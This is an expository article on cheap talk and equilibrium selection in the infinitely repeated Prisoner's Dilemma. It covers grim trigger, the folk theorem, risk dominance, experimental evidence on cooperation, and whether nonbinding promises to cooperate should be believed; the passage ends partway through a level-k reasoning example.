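# Cheap talk and equilibrium selection in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

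## What are the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the folk theorem and cheap talk?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both act selfishly. Researchers in many disciplines use it as the simplest model of why people who could gain by cooperating often fail to. When the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last meeting, cooperation can be stable, but so can mutual selfishness and a great many patterns in between. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which stable pattern the players will reach. Cheap talk, which means messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be verified, might settle it.

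### The game played once

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story to explain the game to psychologists. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but the prosecutor arranges early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

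In the general form, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess). A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

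The economist Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, ran a laboratory experiment with payoffs that make a convenient running example: T = 100, R = 90, P = 80, and S equal to 70 for some participants and 0 for others. One player's points are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 90 | 70 or 0 |
| **Player defects** | 100 | 80 |

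Against a cooperator, defecting earns 100 and cooperating earns 90. Against a defector, defecting earns 80 and cooperating earns 70 or nothing. Defection earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others'.

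Games with different payoffs are hard to compare directly, so Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescale them. They subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers carry the rest:

- g = (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting on a cooperator;
- l = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector.

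In the example game, g is 10/10 = 1 in both versions. The loss l to a cooperator whose partner defects is 1 when S is 70 and 8 when S is 0. Rescaling should leave behaviour unchanged if players care only about relative gains. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested this on pooled experimental data and found no significant effect of the original scale.

### What an uncertain end changes

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know that they will play exactly twenty rounds, both defect in the twentieth, because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Nothing they do in the nineteenth can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result also holds if the players know only the maximum number of rounds, because they can start the argument from that maximum.

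The argument needs a last round to start from, and a game with random continuation has no fixed last round. After every round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. Andres set δ at 0.75: after each round a computer drew a number between 0 and 1, and the game continued if the number was at most 0.75. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 rounds on average. Two players who have reached round twenty still expect to play four more rounds, counting the current one, just as they did at the start. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, stresses how different this is from a game that will stop at an uncertain time before a fixed date, where the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero.

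Researchers call such a game infinitely repeated, even though every actual run ends, because it is mathematically equivalent to an endless game in which players discount future payoffs. A payoff two rounds ahead arrives only with probability δ², so a player weighs it by δ², as an impatient player with a discount factor of δ would in an endless game. The mathematician John Nash pointed out this equivalence in comments on a draft of Flood's report. A high δ can therefore represent either a long expected relationship or patient players, and the calculations are the same. All the rounds played with one partner make up a supergame, and the single Prisoner's Dilemma played in each round is the stage game.

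### Grim trigger and always defect

A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. According to Rasmusen, each player has over two billion strategies in a game of only five rounds. Two simple ones are enough to show most of what matters here. A player following *always defect* defects in every round. A player following *grim trigger* cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

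Suppose your partner follows grim trigger. If you follow it too, you both cooperate throughout, and your expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If you defect, you get T once. Your partner then defects for ever, and the best you can do in reply is to defect as well, so your expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

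δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, since the game looks the same from every round and the comparison repeats itself.

In the example game, the threshold is (100 − 90)/(100 − 80) = 0.5. At δ = 0.75, two cooperating players expect 90/0.25 = 360 points each, while a player who defects in the first round expects 100 + 0.75 × 80/0.25 = 340. The defector gains 10 points in the first round and loses 10 in each later round, and there are three later rounds on average.

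The threshold is 0.5 whether S is 70 or 0, because the formula does not include S. A player who is certain that the partner follows grim trigger never expects to be the lone cooperator, so the size of that loss is irrelevant. But certainty is a strong assumption, and a player who has doubts has to consider S. How much doubt a player can have and still cooperate matters a great deal in practice.

A Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out, because the definition only requires strategies to be best replies along the path of play that actually occurs. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. Grim trigger also meets this standard when δ is above the threshold. Once somebody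 has defected, both players plan to defect for ever, and neither can gain by cooperating alone against a partner who will defect regardless.

Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, usually fails this test. In the example game with S = 70 and δ = 0.75, suppose your partner defects once and both of you then return to tit for tat. If you retaliate, the two of you take turns exploiting each other, and you expect about 349 points from then on. If you let the defection pass, you both return to steady cooperation, and you expect 360. You would rather not punish, so a partner who realizes this has less reason to fear defecting.

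Two players who always defect are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ, no matter how patient they are. If your partner will defect in every round, cooperating earns you P − S less today and changes nothing in later rounds, so defecting is your best reply after every history. In the example game, each of them expects 320 points, 40 fewer than if both cooperated.

### The folk theorem

With δ at 0.75, the example game has at least two equilibria, and more are easy to construct. Two players can defect together for ten rounds and then follow grim trigger. They can also cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, with permanent defection as the penalty for any departure. Both patterns are subgame-perfect. The folk theorem, named for its unclear origins, is the general result about the range of possible equilibrium payoffs.

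The folk theorem concerns average payoffs, with later rounds discounted by δ. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four stage-game outcomes produces it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to if they play their best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is P, because a player who always defects never gets less.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the version of the folk theorem with the simplest threats. If the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does are the average payoffs of an equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof uses the grim trigger argument again. Everyone plays the actions that produce the chosen payoffs until someone deviates, and then everyone switches to the stage-game equilibrium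 forever. Friedman wrote explicitly only about Nash equilibrium, but the strategies are also subgame-perfect, because repeating a stage-game equilibrium is always an equilibrium of the repeated game.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the stage-game equilibrium with the lower minimax benchmark. For every feasible pair of payoffs above the minimax payoffs, there is some level of δ below one such that, at any higher δ, a subgame-perfect equilibrium yields that pair. (They let players condition on a public random draw, such as a coin toss that both can see. Without one, players can come close to the same averages by alternating between outcomes.)

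Holding a player down to the minimax payoff may hurt the punisher, who would then prefer to stop. Their proof solves this by limiting the length of the punishment. After any deviation, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original path, and any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to outweigh the gain from deviating, but short enough that sitting through it and returning to the path is better than receiving the minimax payoff for ever. When δ is close to one, some length satisfies both requirements.

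This extra machinery adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the minimax outcome. Friedman's simple threat can already sustain every feasible payoff pair in which both players average more than P.

That includes some lopsided arrangements. Suppose S is 70, and one player always cooperates while the other repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. With δ near one, the exploited player averages about 83 points a round and the exploiter about 93. Both averages exceed the 80 points from mutual defection, so sufficiently patient players can sustain the arrangement. At δ = 0.75 they cannot, because in the round before each exploitation the exploited player expects a discounted total of 334 points from keeping to the cycle and 340 from defecting. The cycle becomes an equilibrium only when δ reaches about 0.83.

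The patience needed thus varies with the outcome, and when δ is low there may be only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin give a Prisoner's Dilemma, also with a threshold of one half, in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below the threshold. Many others exist once δ reaches it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows which payoffs are possible in equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect 90 points a round over 80, or over 83 for one player and 93 for the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) makes the same point about behaviour. For any finite sequence of moves, some subgame-perfect equilibrium begins with that sequence if δ is close enough to one. The players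 follow the sequence because doing so leads to a good equilibrium afterwards, and any deviation leads to a bad one. So an observer who has watched ten rounds, or a hundred, cannot rule out that the players are in equilibrium.

Equilibrium selection is the question of which of these equilibria people will play. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did the most to draw attention to this question, doubted that theory alone could answer it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared trying to do so to proving by formal deduction "that a particular joke is bound to be funny", and he thought that experimental psychology could help. His own informal experiments showed that people can often coordinate without communicating. When two people win a prize if they name the same positive integer, most choose 1 because it stands out.

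Mutual cooperation may stand out in a similar way, since it is the best outcome that treats both players alike. But cooperating is riskier than naming an integer, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets fewer points than defecting would have guaranteed, and a player who names the wrong integer only misses a prize.

### Cheap talk

Two people who face several equilibria will usually want to discuss which one to play, but the theory described so far does not include communication. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs. These messages do not directly affect payoffs, so a player who promises to cooperate and then defects gets the same 100 points as one who defects without saying anything.

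In their everyday example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and are leaving work in separate cars. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the station. If Susan says which good restaurant she is going to, nothing obliges her to go there and Roberto can't check. But he can believe her because she has no reason to mislead him, so they can meet there.

In Farrell and Rabin's business example, two firms share a market, and each produces so much that prices stay low. One firm proposes that both cut output. The proposal is not a contract, and in many countries it would draw scrutiny from competition authorities. If the firms understand it as an offer to play a trigger strategy, in which they return to high output after any cheating, they have an equilibrium to move to. But each firm would like its rival to accept whether or not it plans to cut its own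 output, so the rival has reason to be suspicious.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, cheap talk should have no effect on players who care only about their own payoffs, because defection is the better move whatever anyone has promised. A promise to follow grim trigger is likewise not credible in the repeated game when δ is below the threshold. Above the threshold there are several equilibria, so messages might influence which one the players choose. They might also have no effect, because if the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make messages informative.

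Talk might make a difference in three ways. One is by changing what a player believes about the partner. In Andres's model, players are unsure whether their partner will cooperate, and less unsure once the two have been able to agree to cooperate.

Talk might also let players renegotiate after one of them breaks an agreement. Under grim trigger, a single defection leaves both players with 80 points a round when they could still earn 90, so both would gain from an apology and a fresh start. If they foresee this, the threat of punishment deters defection less. Andres avoided this problem by letting participants chat only for sixty seconds before the first round.

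Finally, players might use talk to share information about what happened. Everything above assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did. Fudenberg and Maskin note that, even with two players, the theorem can fail when moves are hidden and results depend partly on chance. For example, a firm whose sales drop may not know whether its rival cheated or demand fell. Each player then has some evidence about the past, and comparing it may help them punish more accurately, provided they report it honestly.

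## When players cannot talk, what decides whether they cooperate?

Economists who apply the theory of repeated games often assume that players will cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium. Tirole's 1988 textbook called a version of this assumption a natural way to choose among equilibria. To test whether people behave this way, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 experimental papers, in which 2,415 participants played 32 combinations of δ, g and l. Nearly all played at least seven supergames, usually with a new partner each time, so they had a chance to learn. In the first round of the seventh supergame, 14% cooperated in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% in games where it could.

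So the equilibrium condition matters, but the 49% is an average across games with very different cooperation rates, from 0% in one to 87% in another. Hardly anyone cooperated in the running example with S = 0 (g = 1, l = 8, δ = 0.75), even though δ is well above the equilibrium threshold.

### How much doubt can a cooperator afford?

The equilibrium threshold leaves out strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about which strategy the other will follow. The usual way to measure how much doubt cooperation can survive is to pretend that only two strategies exist, grim trigger and always defect. With δ at 0.75, your expected totals in the example game are:

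| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | 360 | 310 if S = 70, 240 if S = 0 |
| **You always defect** | 340 | 320 |

The top right entry is S in the first round plus 80 points in each of three expected later rounds. Grim trigger therefore earns you 20 points more than always defect if your partner also plays it. If your partner always defects, it earns you 10 points less when S is 70 and 80 points less when S is 0.

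Let p be the probability you assign to your partner playing grim trigger. When S is 70, grim trigger is the better choice if 20p > 10(1 − p), or p above one third. When S is 0, it is the better choice if 20p > 80(1 − p), or p above 0.8.

For the general formula, take the rescaled payoffs, in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0. Your expected totals are

grim trigger: p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l

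always defect: p(1 + g).

Set them equal and collect the terms in p:

p[1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g + l] = l.

Since 1/(1 − δ) − 1 equals δ/(1 − δ), multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

p[δ − (1 − δ)(g − l)] = (1 − δ)l,

and the belief at which you are indifferent is

p* = (1 − δ)l / (δ − (1 − δ)(g − l)).

In the example, p* is 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33 when S is 70 and 2/2.5 = 0.80 when S is 0. Always defect is the better reply to any belief between 0 and p*, a range researchers call its basin of attraction. A larger basin makes cooperation riskier. If δ is below the equilibrium threshold, always defect is better whatever you believe, and p* is defined as 1.

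Risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988, singles out one belief, an even chance of either strategy. Grim trigger risk-dominates always defect if it is the better reply to that 50:50 belief, so if p* is below one half. Putting p = 1/2 into the two totals gives

δ > (g + l)/(1 + g + l) = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The threshold for δ is 20/30 ≈ 0.67 when S is 70 and 90/100 = 0.90 when S is 0. At δ = 0.75, the example game passes the test when S is 70 and fails it when S is 0.

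### Evidence from experiments

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from axioms, conditions that a sensible criterion for predicting cooperation should meet. As *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) summarises them, rescaling the payoffs must not change the prediction, a higher δ must favour cooperation, and cooperation must disappear if S becomes low enough. The criterion must also add up separate contributions from R − P, T − R and P − S, with equal weight on the last two. Much of the result depends on this equal weighting, which assumes that losing a point to a defector deters people as much as passing up a point by not defecting. A 50:50 belief implies the same.

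Blonski and colleagues tested the criterion on 200 participants and found that it had strong predictive power. Two of their games match the two versions of the example, with δ = 0.75 and g = 1 in both, and l = 1 in one and l = 8 in the other. Breitmoser later estimated what participants did in the second half of these sessions. With l = 1, they cooperated 91% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. With l = 8, he reported no figure because fewer than three of the 40 participants had faced that situation at least three times.

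These participants played about ten supergames under each set of payoffs. The 266 New York University undergraduates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) had much more practice. Each played between 23 and 77 supergames, with a randomly chosen partner every time. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 in every session, but R and δ varied.

| δ | R | p* | Cooperation in first rounds |
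|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 32 | 1 | 10% |

Cooperation falls as p* rises, apart from one small reversal near the bottom. The second and third rows are the most useful. The game in the third row produced much less cooperation than the game in the second, although its δ is 0.42 above the equilibrium threshold and the second's is only 0.35 above. A rival measure, how far δ exceeds that threshold, would therefore rank the two games in the wrong order.

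The differences took time to appear. In the first supergame, 57% of subjects cooperated in the first round when R was 48, whichever δ they faced. Over roughly the first 120 rounds of a session, first-round cooperation rose from 47% to 71% in games where grim trigger was risk-dominant. It fell from 31% to 22% where cooperation was an equilibrium but grim trigger was not risk-dominant, and from 29% to 6% where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

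This drift seems to come from people revising their beliefs about the others in the room. In the pooled data, a participant whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with the next partner, who was usually a different person. If early beliefs are close to p*, a few lucky or unlucky encounters could move a group toward cooperation or defection. The three sessions with the same payoffs did sometimes end with very different cooperation rates.

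In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) estimated how cooperation varies with p*. They used the pooled data from the 16th to 20th supergames, when participants had the most experience, covering 996 people in 18 treatments. When p* is above one half, cooperation is low and hardly varies with p*. Below one half, it rises steadily as p* falls. The fitted rate of first-round cooperation is 24% at a p* of 0.69, 50% at 0.33 and about 85% at 0.04.

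They then ran their own experiment, which included a two-player game with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.75. This is the example game with S = 70, in different units. In the last five of 20 supergames, 50.3% of first-round choices were cooperative, almost exactly the fitted rate. So about half of experienced players open by cooperating without talk, which is a good baseline for judging what talk adds in that version of the game.

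Risk dominance is thus nearly necessary for much cooperation, but far from sufficient. In one of Blonski and colleagues' games, p* was 0.35 and δ was 0.875, yet only about a third of participants cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame. It's also unclear whether p* is the best predictor of cooperation. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation too, and the two measures are so highly correlated across the existing experiments (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which does better.

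### Larger groups

If people fail to cooperate because they doubt others will, adding players should reduce cooperation even when the equilibrium threshold stays the same. Suppose you think each of the other players will independently follow grim trigger with probability 0.8. The chance that they all will is 0.8 with one other player, about 0.5 with three and about 0.13 with nine.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested how group size affects cooperation, using groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator were the same at every group size, as was the threshold for grim trigger. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during games that lasted a minute on average. Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% of the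 time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. When T, the lone defector's payoff, was higher, cooperation was lower to begin with and the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant.

Strategic uncertainty predicts the direction of the effect but not the levels of cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann treat every tenth of a second as a round, which makes δ more than 0.998 and grim trigger risk-dominant even in groups of nine. People take longer than a tenth of a second to react, so the calculation probably understates how risky cooperation felt.

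Boczoń and colleagues tested p* more sharply by varying both the group size and the cost of cooperating. In their games, players got the benefit of cooperation only if everybody else in the group cooperated. Going from two players to four at the same payoffs raised p* from 0.33 to 0.69, and first-round cooperation fell from 50% to 3.5%. Cutting the cost of cooperating from $9 to $1 brought p* for four players back to 0.33. First-round cooperation then rose to 79%, well above the pairs' 50%, but cooperation in later rounds was 41%, close to the pairs' 45%. With more than two players, then, p* predicts later cooperation better than first-round cooperation.

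### Are two strategies enough?

People in these experiments could follow many strategies, but p* takes account of only two, always defect and grim trigger. Grim trigger is a reasonable choice because no other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower δ, and a player who uses it against a defector loses out in only one round. Blonski and Spagnolo proved that if any cooperative strategy risk-dominates always defect, grim trigger does too. Replacing grim trigger with tit for tat gives the same p*, because tit for tat also cooperates with itself throughout and loses only the first round to a defector. When Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates of the strategies people use, always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together made up at least 70% in 11 of 17 treatments.

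The choice of strategy used to calculate risk dominance matters more when chance can alter players' moves. An earlier experiment of that kind had found no support for risk dominance calculated with tit for tat. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed its data using a similar strategy that, unlike tit for tat, can be part of an equilibrium. They found that risk dominance could then explain the pattern of cooperation.

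Breitmoser has a more basic objection, that people give up both always defect and grim trigger as δ rises. He analysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 participants in 18 treatments. On average they cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection, and 30% after one player had cooperated and the other had defected, whether they were the defector or the victim. He calls this pattern semi-grim. He estimates that participants start from always defect when δ is low and move through grim trigger to semi-grim as it rises. About half play semi-grim when δ reaches the risk-dominance threshold, and almost all do when it is well above. He also proved that there is a semi-grim equilibrium robust to small disturbances in payoffs and to lapses of memory exactly when δ exceeds that threshold.

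A short calculation shows why the same number appears. Suppose your partner plays semi-grim and you are willing to randomize too, so that cooperating and defecting are worth the same to you whatever the partner does this round. How much do you gain if the partner cooperates instead of defecting? You could defect on the cooperator and get T, or cooperate with the defector and get S. Either way one of you has cooperated and the other has not, so the partner is equally likely to cooperate next round, and the whole difference is T − S. Now compare your own two moves:

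- Defecting on a cooperator earns you T − R more today. To cancel this, it must reduce your partner's chance of cooperating tomorrow by (T − R)/(δ(T − S)).
- Defecting on a defector saves you P − S, so it must reduce that chance by (P − S)/(δ(T − S)).

The first reduction is the drop in the partner's probability of cooperating between mutual cooperation and a mixed round, and the second is the drop between a mixed round and mutual defection. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the two reductions cannot add up to more than 1. That requires δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), the risk-dominance threshold. In the example game with S = 70, each reduction must be 0.44. A partner meets both requirements by cooperating, for example, 95% of the time after mutual cooperation, 51% after a mixed round and 6% after mutual defection. With S = 0, the second reduction would have to be 1.07, which is impossible.

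Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that simple strategies that don't randomize fit most of the data perfectly. After the fourth supergame, and leaving out supergames of one round, five such strategies (the three above, always cooperate, and a tit for tat that opens with defection) match every choice a player made in 84% of cases. This evidence is weaker for supergames of two rounds, where a semi-grim player's choices would also match one of the five about nine times in ten. But the five strategies still account for most of the play in every treatment when Dal Bó and Fréchette look only at longer supergames.

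Players in Boczoń and colleagues' two-player game showed some sign of forgiveness, which grim trigger would not allow. If everyone had followed one of the two strategies, a first-round cooperation rate of 50% would have left only a quarter of pairs cooperating afterwards, but the actual rate in later rounds was 45%. The two accounts differ mostly on what happens after the first round, and both put the change in opening moves at the same δ.

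Another possibility is that people differ in what they want rather than in what they expect. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* develops a theory in which each player has some taste for cooperation. But Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable link between altruism, measured by how much people give away in a separate task, and cooperation in games where it can be an equilibrium.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) measured expectations directly by paying participants to state, before each round, how likely their partner was to cooperate. Participants who used different strategies held different beliefs, and most strategies were best replies, or nearly so, to their users' beliefs. Participants also tended to overestimate how many others used the same strategy as they did. So cooperators and defectors who face the same payoffs can both be acting sensibly,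 given what they expect. Changing those expectations can change the result. When Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat before the game in which almost nobody had cooperated, almost everybody cooperated.

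## Should a rational player believe a free promise to cooperate?

Participants in Boczoń and colleagues' study could chat, but nothing they wrote bound them to cooperate. Game theorists agree that such talk cannot force players out of a bad equilibrium, but they disagree about whether it gives players a good reason to expect a better one.

### Why players can always ignore messages

Any equilibrium of the repeated game, such as the one in which both players always defect, can still be played in equilibrium if we add a stage at the start in which each player sends the other a message. Both players can choose their messages at random, ignore the ones they receive, and then play the original equilibrium. Your partner ignores your message, so a random one is as good as any other. You also lose nothing by ignoring your partner's message, because you learn nothing from a random message. Both of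 you are therefore making best replies.

In a babbling equilibrium, the players' messages carry no information, and the players ignore them. Such an equilibrium exists whether the players talk once before the game or before every round. Every equilibrium of the game without talk, including permanent defection, therefore remains an equilibrium when the players can talk.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but find babbling absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In one of their examples, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant named Sally wants whichever suits her ability. She has no reason to lie, yet in one equilibrium the firm ignores whatever she says. In others, she says "swordfish" to mean that her ability is high, or says "high" to mean low and "low" to mean high.

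Farrell and Rabin argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want to be believed. On this view, a promise to cooperate can fail because the listener doubts it, but not because the listener treats it as noise.

### Tossing a coin with words

With perfect monitoring, both players have seen every past move, so neither can tell the other anything new about the game. Crawford (2019), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, concludes that when players have no private information, talk can add nothing to an equilibrium analysis except a way to break the symmetry between them.

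In the example game with S = 70 and δ = 0.75, suppose one player defects in the first round while the other cooperates. Both then cooperate forever, and any deviation leads to permanent defection. The first-round defector expects 100 + 0.75 × 360 = 370 points and the cooperator expects 70 + 0.75 × 360 = 340. The cooperator would get only 320 by defecting from the start, so this is an equilibrium, but each player would prefer to be the one who defects in the first round.

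Two players who prefer different equilibria can choose between them by each saying "odd" or "even" at the same time. If the words match, they play the equilibrium one player prefers, and if the words differ, they play the other's. A player who picks a word at random with equal probability gives each outcome a 50% chance, whatever the other says, so if both do this, neither can change the odds. Farrell and Rabin suggest this device, a jointly controlled lottery, for a couple choosing between the opera and a prize fight. The players have to speak simultaneously because one who heard the other's word first could choose the outcome.

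The lottery replaces the public coin toss that Fudenberg and Maskin gave their players, and it adds little here. Each player expects 355 points from it, fewer than the 360 they would get by cooperating throughout. It is slightly more useful when δ is only 0.5, because the players can then use it to choose between steady cooperation and the arrangement with one exploited round. This gives them averages of 92.5 and 85 points a round, a pair that no equilibrium reaches without a shared random draw. But a lottery doesn't help two players who both prefer cooperation to defection and only need to trust each other.

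### Two tests of a promise

Talk removes no equilibrium, so any argument that it leads to cooperation has to rest on how players interpret what they hear. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a listener should believe a statement of intent if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. For example, if Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is driving to and he believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too.

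Her message is also self-signalling, which means she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were going somewhere else, she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong restaurant.

A promise to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests. A player whose partner believes the promise earns 100 by defecting and only 90 by cooperating, and wants to be believed whether planning to cooperate or defect.

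The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a message can pass Farrell's test and fail the other. His example is a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, and a lone rabbit hunter does better without competition. The payoffs to Artemis are:

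| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8 | 7 |

Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits together are both equilibria. Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her and hunt stag, she prefers to hunt stag too, which earns her 9 instead of 8, so the message is self-committing. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that earns her 8 instead of 7. She would say the same thing whatever she planned, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that even an explicit agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

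The argument persuaded at least one eminent theorist, John Harsanyi. His 1988 theory of equilibrium selection with Selten put payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everybody, ahead of risk dominance. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Harsanyi had switched to risk dominance alone by 1995 and gave Aumann's arguments as the reason.

Farrell and Rabin replied that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. Farrell had earlier suggested that the disagreement depends on whether Artemis chooses her move or her message first. If she chooses her move first, Aumann's argument is compelling, because a player who has already decided to hunt rabbits has every reason to lie. If she chooses her message first, she should hunt stag if she thinks Calliope believed her.

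### The promise to play grim trigger

If the two players consider only grim trigger and always defect, the repeated game becomes a stag hunt played once, with total expected payoffs in place of the hunters' catch. With S = 70 and δ = 0.75, the payoffs to a player who has promised to play grim trigger are:

| Speaker's real plan | Partner believes it and plays grim trigger | Partner doubts it and always defects | Gain from being believed |
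|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 360 | 310 | 50 |
| **Always defect** | 340 | 320 | 20 |

The promise is self-committing, because a speaker whose partner believes it gets 360 points by keeping it and 340 by breaking it. It is not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to defect also benefits from being believed, by 20 points. An honest speaker benefits more than a liar, so a suitable fee for making the promise could deter only liars, but a free promise can't separate the two.

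A liar gains T − P from one round of exploitation, however patient the players are, because afterwards both defect as they would have done anyway. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to collude would be self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. Firms may be able to arrange this by flooding the market after a betrayal. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot, because a player who always defects gets at least P in every round. Whatever punishment follows, a liar whose partner cooperates once therefore gets 100 from that round plus at least 240 from later rounds, for a total of at least 340.

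Neither test involves S, so both verdicts are the same when S is 0. But the listener then needs to be 80% sure that the speaker will keep the promise, instead of 33% sure. S therefore doesn't affect whether a promise would be kept if believed, but it heavily affects how much trust the listener needs to act on it.

### Reasons to believe it anyway

Crawford objects that Aumann relies entirely on equilibrium reasoning in a situation where players are unsure how the other person thinks. Intelligent people in that position are unlikely to assume that a message can't influence anybody. Once Artemis thinks Calliope might believe her, hunting stag becomes more attractive to Artemis, and Calliope can work this out.

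In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) model this kind of thinking with level-k reasoning, in which players look only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player makes the best reply to an imagined, naive level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Crawford explains that messages get their meaning in these models from the assumption that a level-0 speaker tells the truth.

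The chain is easy to follow in the example game with S = 70, if one player speaks and the other listens:

- A level-1 listener takes the speaker to be naive and truthful, believes the promise, and plays grim trigger because 360 is more than 340.
- A level-2 speaker expects such a listener. She makes the promise and keeps it, again because 360 is more than 340.
- A level-3 listener expects such a speaker, and so believes the promise too.

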